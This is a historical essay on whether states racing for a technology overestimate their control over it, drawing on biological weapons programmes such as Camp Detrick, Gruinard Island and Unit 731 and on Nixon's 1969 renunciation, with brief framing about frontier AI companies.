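# Do states and companies racing for a strategic technology overestimate their control over it?

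## What overestimating control means and how history can test it

States and companies that compete to develop a powerful technology also have to keep it under control. During the twentieth century, several governments built biological, nuclear and missile programmes because they believed a rival might develop the weapons first, and some of those programmes had fatal accidents. Whether their leaders overestimated their control matters now because a small number of companies are competing to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The case for letting them continue rests partly on their confidence that they can secure their models, know what is happening inside their organisations and foresee what a new model will do. Outsiders should discount that confidence if competitors tend to overrate such abilities, but if competitors mostly judge the danger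 correctly and go ahead anyway, better information alone will not slow them down.

### Races and control

A race is a contest in which an actor speeds up because it believes that a rival may get a technology first, even if the rival is not trying very hard. Much of the American work on biological weapons during the Second World War responded to a perceived German threat, although *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* points out that Japan was far more active in the field. The University of Bradford's *The History of Offensive Biological Weapons Programmes* calls the parallel British fears of Germany "erroneous". Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describe a similar worry at the start of Japan's programme. Its founder, the army doctor Shiro Ishii, surveyed other countries' work and concluded that Japan risked falling behind.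 He also reasoned that the Geneva Protocol would not have banned such weapons unless they had real potential.

Historians disagree about how far rivalry drove these programmes. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), argue that in most cases nobody knows the precise motives, and that American officials used poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme but did not start one because of them. Influential scientists often pressed for the weapons with only a vague idea of their military use. Biological programmes were also unusual as arms races, because governments could not measure a rival's secret laboratories the way naval rivals before 1914 could count each other's battleships. These are good reasons to doubt that fear of a rival explains why the programmes existed. They matter less for the question of safety, since a programme that began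 for other reasons may still hurry once its managers believe they have a competitor. But they do mean that blaming racing for an accident in a weapons programme requires evidence that competitive pressure affected work in the laboratory.

Control has three parts, and an actor can have one without the others. The first is containment, which means keeping something dangerous inside the place where people handle it. Containment failed at Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant. The second is knowing what one's own programme is doing. Hitler forbade offensive work on biological weapons, but the SS pursued it anyway, according to research by Erhard Geissler that Cross and Carus cite. The third is prediction. Physicists who design a nuclear test, for example, have to predict how large the explosion will be.

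States and companies overestimate their control over a technology when they believe, before the event, that their control is better than the evidence then available or the later outcomes justify. These two standards can lead to different judgments, because a careful laboratory may have an accident through bad luck, and a careless one may go for years without an accident while its managers grow more confident.

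### Containment, infection and safety culture

A microbiology laboratory contains a sample first with the equipment around it, such as an enclosed cabinet with filtered air, and then with the building and the rules for entering and leaving it. Laboratories in the United States and the European Union now work at one of four biosafety levels, the fourth being the strictest.

People are a weak point in any such system. A worker with a laboratory-acquired infection, an illness caught from a microbe handled at work, can carry the microbe out of the building because symptoms may take days to appear. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet army institute outside Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague in 1937 during an experiment on a new vaccine. Feeling well, Berlin travelled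 to Moscow to give a report and infected two other people there. All three died. The local health authorities acted fast enough to stop the disease from spreading further. Kremlin officials concluded that the institute had endangered the capital and ordered it to move to an island in a lake some 350 kilometres away.

Whether rules and equipment work in practice depends a good deal on safety culture, the shared habits that decide whether people follow safety rules, report mistakes and can stop work. A technician who tears a glove has to believe that reporting it is better than keeping quiet. In some programmes that belief would have been hard to hold. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet secret police arrested many microbiologists in the late 1930s to exploit their expertise cheaply, and put some of them to work as prisoners. Such a prisoner would have been unlikely to halt an experiment because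 something looked wrong.

### Why an accident proves little on its own

Berlin's death was a failure of containment, but it does not show that anyone was overconfident, because a person can judge a risk correctly and still be unlucky.

An accident is evidence that people overestimated their control, but it may not settle the question. Suppose the director of a laboratory puts the chance of an escape at 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one escape over twenty years would then be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the true risk were 10 per cent a year, that chance would be about 88 per cent, nearly five times as high. But an observer who had thought the lower figure nine times as likely as the higher one should still favour it by nearly two to one after learning that at least one escape had occurred. A few years without an escape are weak evidence too, because a laboratory with a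 10 per cent annual risk has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years without one.

A fair test compares a belief recorded beforehand with what then happened, preferably over many cases. The record may be a forecast, a risk assessment, a letter or meeting minutes. Decisions are also evidence of what people believed, but they are less reliable. People who put an institute that handles plague on the edge of a capital city may have thought the risk was small, thought it was worth taking, or not thought about it.

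### Three explanations and four questions

Those possibilities correspond roughly to three explanations of an accident under competition. The first is misjudgement, in which leaders had the relevant information, or could easily have had it, but were too optimistic. The second is knowing acceptance, in which leaders understood the danger roughly correctly but went ahead because losing the race seemed worse. In the third, leaders were never told of the trouble, because subordinates hid it or secrecy kept the information from reaching them.

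The explanations call for different remedies. Independent review may correct a misjudgement, but it will do little to restrain leaders who already know the odds and accept them. Restraining them requires changing what they stand to lose if the rival wins, perhaps through an agreement with that rival. Leaders who are not told about problems need channels for bad news to reach them. Their ignorance is also a failure of control. A minister who wrongly assumes they would hear of any serious accident has overestimated how well the government knows its own programme.

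Claims of ignorance deserve some suspicion, however. Cross and Carus note that Rhodesia's political leaders tried hard to distance themselves from responsibility for a biological programme in which they were complicit. One organisation can also fit all three explanations at once, if a technician misjudges a leak, a plant manager accepts it to meet a target, and a minister never hears of it.

Four questions help to separate the explanations in any particular case:

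1. Whom did the actor think it was racing?
2. How did that pressure reach the people doing the work?
3. What escaped or failed?
4. What did leaders believe before and after?

Pressure from a rival may take the form of a deadline, a production target, a shortened round of tests or a secrecy rule that keeps outside inspectors away. If none of these is visible, rivalry is a poor explanation for an accident. Leaders' actions after an accident can reveal what they believed before it. Officials who had knowingly accepted the risk to Moscow would have had little reason to move the plague institute after three deaths, so the 1937 order is some evidence that they had not knowingly accepted that risk. But they kept the programme going, and from then on they could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. Zilinskas's account of Berlin's accident does not mention fear of a foreign rival.

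### Five programmes and a treaty

*A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)* (Carus 2017) counts twenty-three states that had, probably had or possibly had such programmes. According to Cross and Carus, most of the programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never possessed effective weapons. The chronology below covers five of the better-known ones. For Iraq it draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Iraq Biological Overview* and on *Biological Warfare* (2004), a volume of the final report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion. The other dates come mainly from Grunden and Tuovinen and from Zilinskas.

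| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1925 | Governments sign the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their development. |
| 1928 | A secret Soviet decree orders offensive and defensive biological programmes. |
| 1932 | Ishii begins Japan's programme and sets up research facilities in occupied Manchuria. |
| 1936 | Ishii's operation becomes the army's Unit 731. Britain forms a committee on microbiological warfare. |
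| 1939–1945 | Japan uses biological weapons against Soviet troops and, on a large scale, in China. |
| 1940 | Britain opens a biological research facility at Porton Down. |
| 1943 | The United States establishes a formal programme, with its centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland. |
| 1959 | Britain declares that it will end offensive research. |
| 1969 | President Nixon renounces offensive biological weapons. |
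| 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature. At about the same time the Soviet Union starts a second, larger programme based on genetic engineering. |
| 1975 | The Convention enters into force. |
| 1985 | Iraq renews an effort that it had begun in the early 1970s. |
| 1991 | Iraq tells United Nations inspectors that it has no offensive programme. |
| 1992 | President Yeltsin admits that the Soviet Union broke the Convention, and declares the programme over. |
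| 1995 | Iraq admits its offensive programme after a senior official defects. |

Other accounts give different dates, mostly because they differ on what counts as a programme. The University of Bradford's list starts the Soviet programme in 1973 and ends the British one in 1970, while NTI dates Iraq's pursuit of offensive weapons to the years after 1985.

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or to help anyone else obtain them. They must also destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that 189 states have joined. The treaty permits work on microbes and toxins for protective and other peaceful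 purposes, so whether an experiment is lawful may depend on its aim.

A member that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate, but the treaty has no mandatory inspection system. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. A government that suspected a rival of cheating has therefore had to rely largely on its own intelligence, which has a poor record. Western agencies seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's programme, Cross and Carus write, and towards the end of the Cold War American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one.

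### The limits of the record

Secrecy limits the evidence the test needs most, which is evidence of what leaders believed. All the contemporary documents on the Soviet offensive programme remained classified when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and the officers and officials who ran it had spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. What outsiders know comes mostly from scientists in its civilian branch, and even the managers among them lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. They can describe what went wrong in the laboratories much better than what the Politburo believed. In Iraq only a handful of leaders knew of the programme, and in 1991 they ordered subordinates to erase all evidence of it. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) adds that some subjects remain obscure because nobody has done the academic research.

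Many of the surviving witnesses had something to gain. The United States gave Ishii and other members of Unit 731 immunity from prosecution in exchange for their research data. Soviet defectors told their stories to Western hosts, and since Yeltsin's time Russian officials have gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball fabricated intelligence about his country's biological weapons, and American officials relied on it before the 2003 invasion. Memoirs and interviews are still useful evidence, but a claim about whether leaders knew of a danger is stronger when it does not flatter the person making it.

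Hindsight distorts the judgement even of people with no stake in the outcome. After a disaster, investigators search the files for warnings and usually find some. The same files may hold equally urgent warnings of disasters that never came, and a leader who had acted on all of them would have stopped all work. A fair test weighs the warnings that proved right against all the other information the leader had at the time.

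Perhaps the most serious gap is that histories often give the number of accidents but seldom the amount of work that went well. Ten infections in a year among 100 workers would be a rate of one in ten, while ten infections over 25 years among 4,000 workers would be one in 10,000 per worker per year. Selection effects also distort the record, because the cases open to study are not a random sample. Large programmes leave more traces than small ones, and an outbreak in a city attracts investigators while a quiet decade does not, so the known cases probably make control look worse than it was. Concealed accidents have the opposite effect, and nobody can say which bias is larger. The United States offers the best chance of reducing the uncertainty, since most of the documents that explain Nixon's 1969 decision are open to the public.

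## The American biological weapons programme, 1943 to 1969

The American biological weapons programme left one of the fullest accident records of any weapons programme. Its safety officers counted infections for more than two decades, tried a series of remedies and complained in writing when the remedies worked less well than they had hoped. Historians can therefore compare how much control the officers believed they had with what happened to the workers.

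### The rush to open Camp Detrick

In the early 1930s most American officers who thought about germ weapons considered them impractical. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel 2021), a dissertation on the programme's scientists, describes how that view changed. British and Canadian scientists, worried that Germany already had a working biological weapon, had started their own programmes in the late 1930s, and Japan was using germs in China. In 1942 a National Academy of Sciences committee convened for the secretary of war reported that the use of bacterial weapons was "entirely possible, even probable" (quoted in *Pandora's Gamble*, Young's 2023 history of laboratory accidents). By the spring of 1943 the Army was building laboratories on a small airfield outside Frederick, Maryland, which it renamed Camp Detrick.

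The camp had safety rules almost from the start. Young dates the order that set up its safety programme to 17 May 1943, and Vogel writes that a separate Safety Division followed in August. A year later the division had 86 staff, about 4 per cent of everyone at the camp. But it worked mostly to keep microbes inside the camp. Incinerators burned the air that left the laboratories, a treatment plant heated the sewage, and workers had to shower and change their clothes. These measures protected the people of Frederick and the programme's secrecy. An outbreak in the town would be disastrous "because of the resultant publicity", according to the official history that Vogel quotes.

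The scientists got much less protection. Young writes that they did much of their work with dangerous microbes on open benchtops, and that the head of each laboratory largely decided what precautions to take. Many researchers measured out liquids by sucking them into a glass tube, and occasionally got live bacteria in their mouths. The Navy's sister laboratory banned this practice in 1943, but Camp Detrick did not ban it until 1950. Theodor Rosebury, who led one of the research teams and nearly died of psittacosis (parrot fever) after an accident, later wrote that the Safety Division had done a good job of protecting the surrounding community, but pointedly did not say the same about its protection of his colleagues.

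The camp's leaders seem to have known that the work might kill people and to have accepted that risk, at a time when they thought Germany and Japan might be ahead. They planned for secret autopsies and sealed caskets, and asked at least some workers to sign away control over their bodies in case a weapon agent killed them. Cora Downs, who helped lead the research on the bacterial disease tularemia, or rabbit fever, called the work "as dangerous and important as actual combat".

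They misjudged other parts of the danger. The laboratories had relied on the sewage plant since the war, but tests in the late 1940s showed that it did not kill the hardiest microbes, and engineers had to rebuild much of it. Nobody recorded an outbreak in Frederick, though Vogel doubts that anyone would have noticed a small escape. Secrecy also kept information from people who needed it. The doctors at the camp hospital came from the ordinary Army pool, and some knew little about the camp's work. In October 1944 they treated three patients who had been accidentally exposed to anthrax and probably had the lung form of the disease, but the doctors did not diagnose it or look for the bacterium.

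### Counting the infections

Major Harold Ellingson, the post surgeon, estimated that between 13 and 48 per cent of laboratory workers became infected, depending on the microbe they handled. Young counts 70 infected workers in 1944 and 1945, and more than 145 from 1943 to 1950, with no recorded deaths in those years.

Ellingson's percentages and Young's counts can be reconciled because they cover different groups of people. If 86 people made up 4 per cent of the camp, it had about 2,150 people in 1944, and 70 infections in two years come to about 1.6 per cent of them a year. Ellingson left out the typists and guards and counted only people who worked with a given microbe, so his figures are the better measure of how well the laboratories contained the microbes. All these numbers are probably too low, because the wartime hospital was poor at recognising the diseases.

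*Germs*, a history of American biological weapons, reports 456 infections and three deaths across the whole programme. The breakdown below comes from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010), a review of the Army laboratory now on the site. Brucellosis is a livestock disease that can cause recurring fevers in people, glanders is a disease of horses, and Q fever resembles a severe flu. Venezuelan equine encephalitis is a viral disease that can inflame the brain.

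| Disease | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 27 | 4 | 0 |
| Tularemia | 43 | 107 | 11 |
| Brucellosis | 51 | 43 | 1 |
| Glanders | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Q fever | 0 | 32 | 23 |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | 0 | 18 | 7 |
| Plague | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 128 | 205 | 42 |

These add up to 375, fewer than 456, partly because the list leaves out some diseases that workers caught during the war, such as psittacosis. The sources also disagree about the deaths. Vogel reports that inhaled anthrax killed one worker in 1951 and another in 1958, although the National Research Council lists only one inhaled case for the decade. Vogel attributes the third death, in 1964, to viral encephalitis, but *Germs* attributes it to Bolivian haemorrhagic fever.

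Camp Detrick was not unusually careless by the standards of the time. In civilian laboratories, some of the same microbes infected most or all of the people who worked on them, according to Vogel, and the National Institutes of Health had outbreaks at least as bad. Those laboratories were not racing Germany or the Soviet Union, so rivalry cannot be the main reason so many of Detrick's workers fell ill, though it does explain why so many people were handling such microbes.

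The War Department gave the public a rosier account. In a press release of January 1946, reprinted in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, it credited "extraordinary precautions" with keeping the number of proven infections to sixty, and said that 52 of the patients had recovered completely and the other eight were recovering satisfactorily. But the Safety Division's case records, as Young reports them, show that at least nine of 17 workers who caught brucellosis during the war ended up with a permanent disability or a medical discharge. Officials may not yet have known how long the disease could last, or they may have wanted to reassure people. Only the first explanation would mean that they overestimated their control, because in the second case they may have known how serious the infections were.

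Accidental infections also had some value to the people running the research. Until 1953, infected workers were the programme's only source of observations on how these diseases affect people, according to the Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick*. There is no sign that anyone let accidents happen for that reason.

### Wedum's reforms

Arnold Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, arrived in 1946 and soon took charge of the Safety Division. Most microbiologists then regarded occasional infections as part of the job. Wedum thought good equipment and good management could in principle prevent all of them.

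His staff investigated each infection, and the camp's doctors presumed that it came from the laboratory until they had evidence otherwise. In November 1950, for example, they opened a file on Sherwood Davis, who had come to the hospital with a fever that reached 104°F. Davis washed the laboratories' glassware and did no experiments, but Young describes his job as far riskier than most people knew.

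Most of the infections did not follow any obvious accident. Wedum's team looked for the cause by repeating ordinary laboratory tasks with harmless bacteria and sampling the air. They found that almost every task released tiny droplets that anyone in the room could breathe in. For decades, skilled scientists had overestimated their control because they thought careful handling would protect them. Their colleagues in universities and hospitals, who were not racing an enemy, had made the same mistake.

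The main remedy was the safety cabinet. Simple cabinets draw air away from the worker, and the strictest kind is sealed, with gloves built into the wall. Camp Detrick had 62 cabinets by 1953. Vogel cites an estimate that even a simple commercial model cost $1,000 to $3,000 installed in 1961, when a typical microbiologist earned around $7,000 a year. The division also required vaccination, sometimes with experimental vaccines. Some workers had objected to the experimental vaccines during the war, and their superiors had moved those workers out of the laboratories.

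Wedum also needed people to report their mistakes. The National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011) says that staff could report an exposure without facing discipline. But Vogel writes that the Safety Division changed its procedures twice in the late 1950s before settling on a rule against retaliation, and infers that workers had responded to earlier, more intrusive investigations by hiding information. In a 1959 survey, only 49 per cent of laboratory workers said that their supervisor always encouraged them to report minor accidents. For most of the programme, then, its managers cannot have known how often something went wrong.

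Scientists resisted the new safety rules for several reasons. Young describes a culture of self-sacrifice among people who did not want safety to get in the way of their research. Vogel emphasises professional pride more, because the rules told experienced microbiologists that techniques they had spent years perfecting were dangerous. Some were still pipetting by mouth in the 1960s. In 1964 Wedum told a group of safety experts that medical researchers were more reluctant than engineers or chemists to accept scrutiny of their work. These attitudes would have been familiar in a civilian laboratory, but patriotism probably added to the resistance. *Germs* reports William Patrick, one of the programme's scientists, saying that he had no regrets about catching Q fever, since it had all been in the line of duty.

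### Which measures worked

In *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents in unvaccinated laboratory workers*, Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2004) used the programme's illness records for 1943 to 1969 to compare infections before and after each new safety measure and vaccine. They found that the effect of these measures depended on how many microbes it takes to make a person ill.

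Protective clothing and training prevented most infections where it takes many bacteria to infect someone, as with anthrax, glanders and plague. The National Research Council's 2011 report lists 23 cases of skin anthrax in 1944 and 1945, but only two from 1948 to 1952, after workers had begun to wear long-sleeved gowns and tape their gloves.

The same measures, even with cabinets, fell short against diseases that a few microbes can cause. Tularemia infected about 15 workers a year from 1953 to 1959, although the first cabinets had arrived several years earlier. An early vaccine made the illness milder but did not prevent it. After a better vaccine arrived in 1959, the average fell to about one case a year. Q fever fell from 3.4 cases a year to none after its vaccine was introduced, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis fell from 1.9 to 0.6 after its own.

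The National Research Council thinks the cabinets probably performed worse than expected because users did not keep up their technical skills. Workers also received early brucellosis vaccines for nine years, but these gave no protection.

Several measures changed at once, so these comparisons cannot fully separate their effects. Vogel gives more of the credit for the improvement in the 1960s to the sealed cabinets, which the camp could by then afford in larger numbers. The figures by decade suggest that vaccines explain the improvement for some diseases and cabinets for others. Q fever kept infecting workers in the early 1960s and almost stopped once they had a vaccine. Brucellosis had no effective vaccine, but cases fell from 43 to one after new rules confined all work on it to sealed cabinets. The laboratories may also have done less work on brucellosis by then, which would weaken the case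 for the cabinets.

Wedum, who was responsible for safety, had hoped to eliminate laboratory infections, but by 1960 his measurements had convinced him that he had been too optimistic. He wrote that the number of infections had not fallen in six years, which was no cause for alarm in itself but showed that the division was missing its objectives. He also warned that if the microbes under study became more dangerous, the current infection rate would force the camp to cut back or stop some projects.

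He also explained why the camp did not put sealed cabinets everywhere. Doing so would reduce infections further, but it would have "the undesirable effect of decreasing the funds available for research", so he recommended them only for selected work. By 1960, at least, the people in charge of safety understood the remaining danger fairly well and accepted some of it so that research could go faster.

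### Safety during the Cold War

The Korean War began in June 1950. In October the secretary of defence approved continuing the biological programme, largely because of the Soviet threat and a belief that North Korean and Chinese forces would use such weapons. Infections at Camp Detrick then rose to their highest level, despite the new cabinets, and the first death came in 1951.

The rise is consistent with competitive pressure making people careless, but it could also reflect the programme's growth. Without yearly figures for the number of people at risk, nobody can say how much of it came from haste. The war also brought in money, some of which paid for the cabinets.

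The 1960s are harder to reconcile with the idea that racing undermines safety. The Cold War continued and the programme's budget grew to $38 million by 1966, yet recorded infections fell by about four-fifths from the 1950s to the 1960s. A race that lasts for decades gives people time to learn what is making them ill. The National Research Council drew a similar lesson from Detrick, that work repeating the same procedures is less hazardous than work in which techniques and equipment keep changing. The most dangerous periods were probably the sudden expansions of 1943 and the early 1950s, when the camp was taking on new people and new tasks at the same time.

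Rivalry did affect what Detrick told outsiders. When a worker caught plague in 1959, Detrick was legally required to tell the World Health Organization. Vogel writes that it reported the case late to avoid attracting attention while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was visiting the United States.

The Army was worse at predicting what would happen outside the laboratory. In September 1950, to find out how vulnerable an American city would be to a biological attack, it sprayed the San Francisco Bay area with bacteria it considered harmless. Infections with one of the species it used rose in the sprayed communities over the next few years. The military called this a coincidence, while many civilian doctors blamed the test. The question remains unsettled, but doctors now know that the species can infect people with weakened immune systems, so the Army was wrong to consider it harmless. The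 family of one person who died sued the government and lost, because the court regarded the decision to spray as part of national defence planning. The full extent of such testing became public only in 1977.

### Nixon's renunciation

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test range in Utah, after an open-air trial of a nerve agent. The Army paid the ranchers but was slow to accept responsibility. The accident was chemical, but it also hurt the biological programme because politicians and journalists usually treated the two as one subject. Melvin Laird, who became secretary of defence in January 1969, told his staff to stop using the joint abbreviation CBW because it lumped together two separate programmes, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

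Laird asked for a review of policy, and President Nixon ordered one that spring. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ran it. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list representatives of the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA among the officials who met on 30 October. Kissinger asked them to discuss biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which made it easier to give up one and keep the other. On 10 November, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) set out the alternatives for the National Security Council. Laird favoured ending the offensive biological programme, while the Joint Chiefs opposed giving up all offensive work.

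Kissinger also took advice from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom he knew from his years there. Meselson had helped persuade more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and that by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to obtain a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A letter to Kissinger dated 25 August 1969 (Meselson CBW Archive, 1969) reported that a group of participants at a meeting had called for a very comprehensive study and debate before the government announced its position.

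It is unclear how much Meselson's advice mattered. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) features it prominently and says that the National Security Council "overwhelmingly agreed" that the weapons were unnecessary. But the foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, and its account passes over the objections of the Joint Chiefs. It also wrongly says that Nixon stopped all research.

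On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons and limit its research to defence. One reason he gave was that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Kissinger's order putting the decision into effect, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, required a committee of senior officials to review the remaining research every year. In 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA officers had kept a small stock of toxins in defiance of the president's order.

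### Why the United States gave the weapons up

Several of Nixon's other decisions fit badly with the explanation his speech suggests, that the government left the race because it doubted its control over biological weapons. A chemical weapon had killed the sheep in Utah, but Nixon kept the chemical stockpile for retaliation and promised only not to use lethal chemicals first. Defensive research continued at Detrick on many of the same microbes, so the people of Frederick still lived beside them. Nixon's stated doubts were about what the weapons would do in a war. If fear of a leak had been decisive, he would probably have closed or moved the laboratories.

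Even those doubts were open to dispute inside the government. The Army's textbook says that scientists had clearly established by the 1960s that biological weapons were feasible and could be effective on the battlefield. Jonathan Tucker, in a book review also called *Biological Warfare*, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort were finally producing results.

Nuclear weapons made it much easier for the United States to give up biological weapons. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled in his memoirs that the president saw no use for germs as a deterrent, because the United States would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The remark is good evidence because it was private and less flattering than the public explanation, but it rests on Safire's memory alone.

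But nuclear weapons cannot explain the timing of Nixon's decision. The United States had had them since 1945 and kept its biological programme for another 24 years. The Soviet Union had them too, and it responded to Nixon's decision by secretly expanding its own biological programme. By 1969, however, Americans were protesting against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and a new president had less reason to defend his predecessors' policies. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), which introduces a case study of the episode, attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

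The two explanations overlap, since an unpredictable weapon is less useful to a general than a reliable one, and a country with a nuclear arsenal can more easily do without such a weapon. Doubts about control probably influenced Nixon, but mainly because they made biological weapons seem less useful when the United States could already do without them. A government with no other way to deter an attack might have had the same doubts and kept the weapons.

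American officials were less successful at judging their rival. Edward Proctor represented the CIA at the October meeting. The intelligence agencies had prepared an estimate of Soviet chemical and biological capabilities, which appears in a collection of documents from Air University. Yet the CIA misread where Soviet policy was heading, and nobody in Washington seems to have foreseen that Moscow would sign a ban and secretly build a larger programme. Soviet leaders probably made that choice only after 1969, so there was no plan yet to discover. A better forecast might not have changed Nixon's mind, because he relied on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack and did not have to trust the Soviet Union to give up its biological weapons.

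## Germ weapons in the open air: China, Scotland and the Aral Sea

A laboratory can contain a microbe in a sealed cabinet, but armies that released germs on battlefields and test ranges relied on distance, wind and exclusion zones to protect bystanders. Secrecy weakened that protection, because an army hiding a test could not easily explain why people should stay away.

### Zhejiang, 1942

In April 1942 American aircraft bombed Tokyo and flew on towards airfields in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The Japanese army launched a campaign to destroy the airfields, during which Unit 731 and a sister unit in Nanjing attacked the area with germs. Japanese soldiers then reportedly entered areas their own side had contaminated. Sheldon Harris's *Factories of Death* (1994), a history of the Japanese programme, puts the toll at more than 10,000 Japanese casualties and 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera.

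Both figures come from a Japanese prisoner whom American officers interrogated late in the war. He said he had seen the number of deaths in statistics at the Nanjing unit's headquarters, and he thought the true number was higher because his superiors usually lowered unpleasant figures. He had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own army, but he was repeating someone else's count from memory. Later writers disagree about which attack he was describing. *Biological Warfare: A Historical Perspective* (Christopher, Cieslak and colleagues, 1997) gives the same two figures for an attack on the city of Changde in 1941. Cholera and dysentery were also common in wartime China, so some of the soldiers would have fallen ill anyway.

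The evidence for the attacks themselves is much stronger. It includes testimony from members of the units and a Japanese staff officer's diaries, and a Tokyo court accepted in 2002 that Japan had waged germ warfare in China. The attacks probably made some Japanese soldiers ill, but the figure of 10,000 is too poorly supported to rely on heavily.

If the story is even roughly right, the army made a fairly basic mistake. These units were officially responsible for preventing epidemics and purifying water, so they knew how cholera spreads. Either they did not tell ordinary commanders which places to avoid, or they warned them too late. A race with a foreign programme does not explain the failure, since Japan was already using the weapon in a war.

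### Gruinard Island

The British thought they were racing Germany. In 1942 and 1943 a team from Porton Down under the bacteriologist Paul Fildes exposed tethered sheep to anthrax on Gruinard, an island of about two square kilometres just off north-west Scotland. The researchers assumed that any spores blown off the island would fall harmlessly into the sea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Anthrax' Island*.

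The team had more trouble with the dead sheep. They meant to bury the carcasses by blowing up a cliff above them, but the Ross-shire Journal reports that the blast sent some out to sea. At least three sheep washed up on the mainland in September 1942. Much of the account of what happened next comes from a Ministry of Agriculture file, declassified in 1999, which the history blog smothpubs (2013) summarises. In February 1943 the local inspector of animal health, A. C. Urquhart, reported that animals were dying near the bay and that one heifer was a suspected anthrax case. Fildes thought winter storms must have disturbed the grave. He did not want to send a party to search the beaches, because then "the whole thing would get out".

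Officials never settled how many animals the tests had killed. In 1968 a minister told Parliament that three cases of anthrax in cattle could reasonably be attributed to Gruinard, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of debates. In 2002 a defence minister said that seven cattle, two horses, three cats and between 30 and 50 sheep had died on the nearby mainland by March 1943, but that the Ministry of Agriculture blamed anthrax for only two of the deaths.

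A security officer proposed blaming the outbreak on a sheep from a Greek ship, to keep news of the experiments from reaching Germany. Fildes approved of this "ingenious solution", but Urquhart wrote that Gruinard was "too close" to the mainland and that "you may get away with it this time". Officials eventually paid the owners without admitting anything. Privately, the Ministry of Agriculture thought the government owed the money because carelessness by its own agents had probably caused the outbreak. Another heifer died of anthrax that September, and Fildes conceded that Gruinard was the most plausible source.

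The researchers more likely misjudged the risk of an escape than knowingly accepted it. They cared a great deal about secrecy, which a diseased carcass on a public beach would seriously threaten, so they would hardly have disposed of the sheep that way if they had expected them to float. There is no sign that fear of Germany made them careless with the carcasses. That fear did more harm afterwards, when it gave officials a reason not to search the beaches or tell farmers why their animals were dying.

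The assumption about the wind was also less reliable than it had seemed. In 1981 protesters left contaminated soil outside Porton Down, and its head, Rex Watson, went back over the wartime data. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, published his conclusions in 2022. Watson wrote that the wind direction had been "at the limit of safety" during at least one test, and that anthrax might have passed over the mainland coast. He doubted that contamination on that scale would be a significant hazard. A colleague advised against disturbing "the sleeping dog". As far as anyone knows, the ministry never tested the two headlands Watson identified, so it could not find out whether the wartime precautions had worked.

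Fildes told a War Cabinet subcommittee in June 1945 that Gruinard would not be fit for normal use for at least 30 years and that he had "no idea how to clean the island up". In 1966 Porton's director of microbiological research thought decontamination would take 100 years. The blog counts the first forecast as too low and the second as too high, but neither had a fair test, because the Ministry of Defence cleaned up the island in 1986. An independent advisory group concluded that the treatment had worked, but it wanted a public demonstration that the land was as usable as any mainland farm before the island returned to civilian ownership. The government arranged for a local farmer to provide one, according to Hansard. It declared the island safe in 1990, 48 years after the first tests, and promised to do any further work needed over the next 150 years.

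### The *Carella*

After the war the British moved their trials to sea, alternating between the Caribbean and Scotland. The 1952 series, Operation Cauldron, took place off the mainland-facing side of the Isle of Lewis in the Outer Hebrides. A notice at Stornoway harbour warned fishermen about a danger area for "special trials" but did not mention germs.

On the evening of 15 September, the last day of the series, the captain of the trials ship *Ben Lomond* was about to begin a test with plague bacteria. smothpubs' *More on 2012 anniversaries* (2012) reconstructs what happened next from an Admiralty file. At 19.01 the captain saw a trawler, the *Carella*, coming round the headland to the north. He reckoned that nothing dangerous could reach it for fifteen minutes, which he thought was ample time to make it change course, and at 19.02 he ordered the test to begin. His crew signalled frantically,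 but the *Carella* kept going and crossed the danger area.

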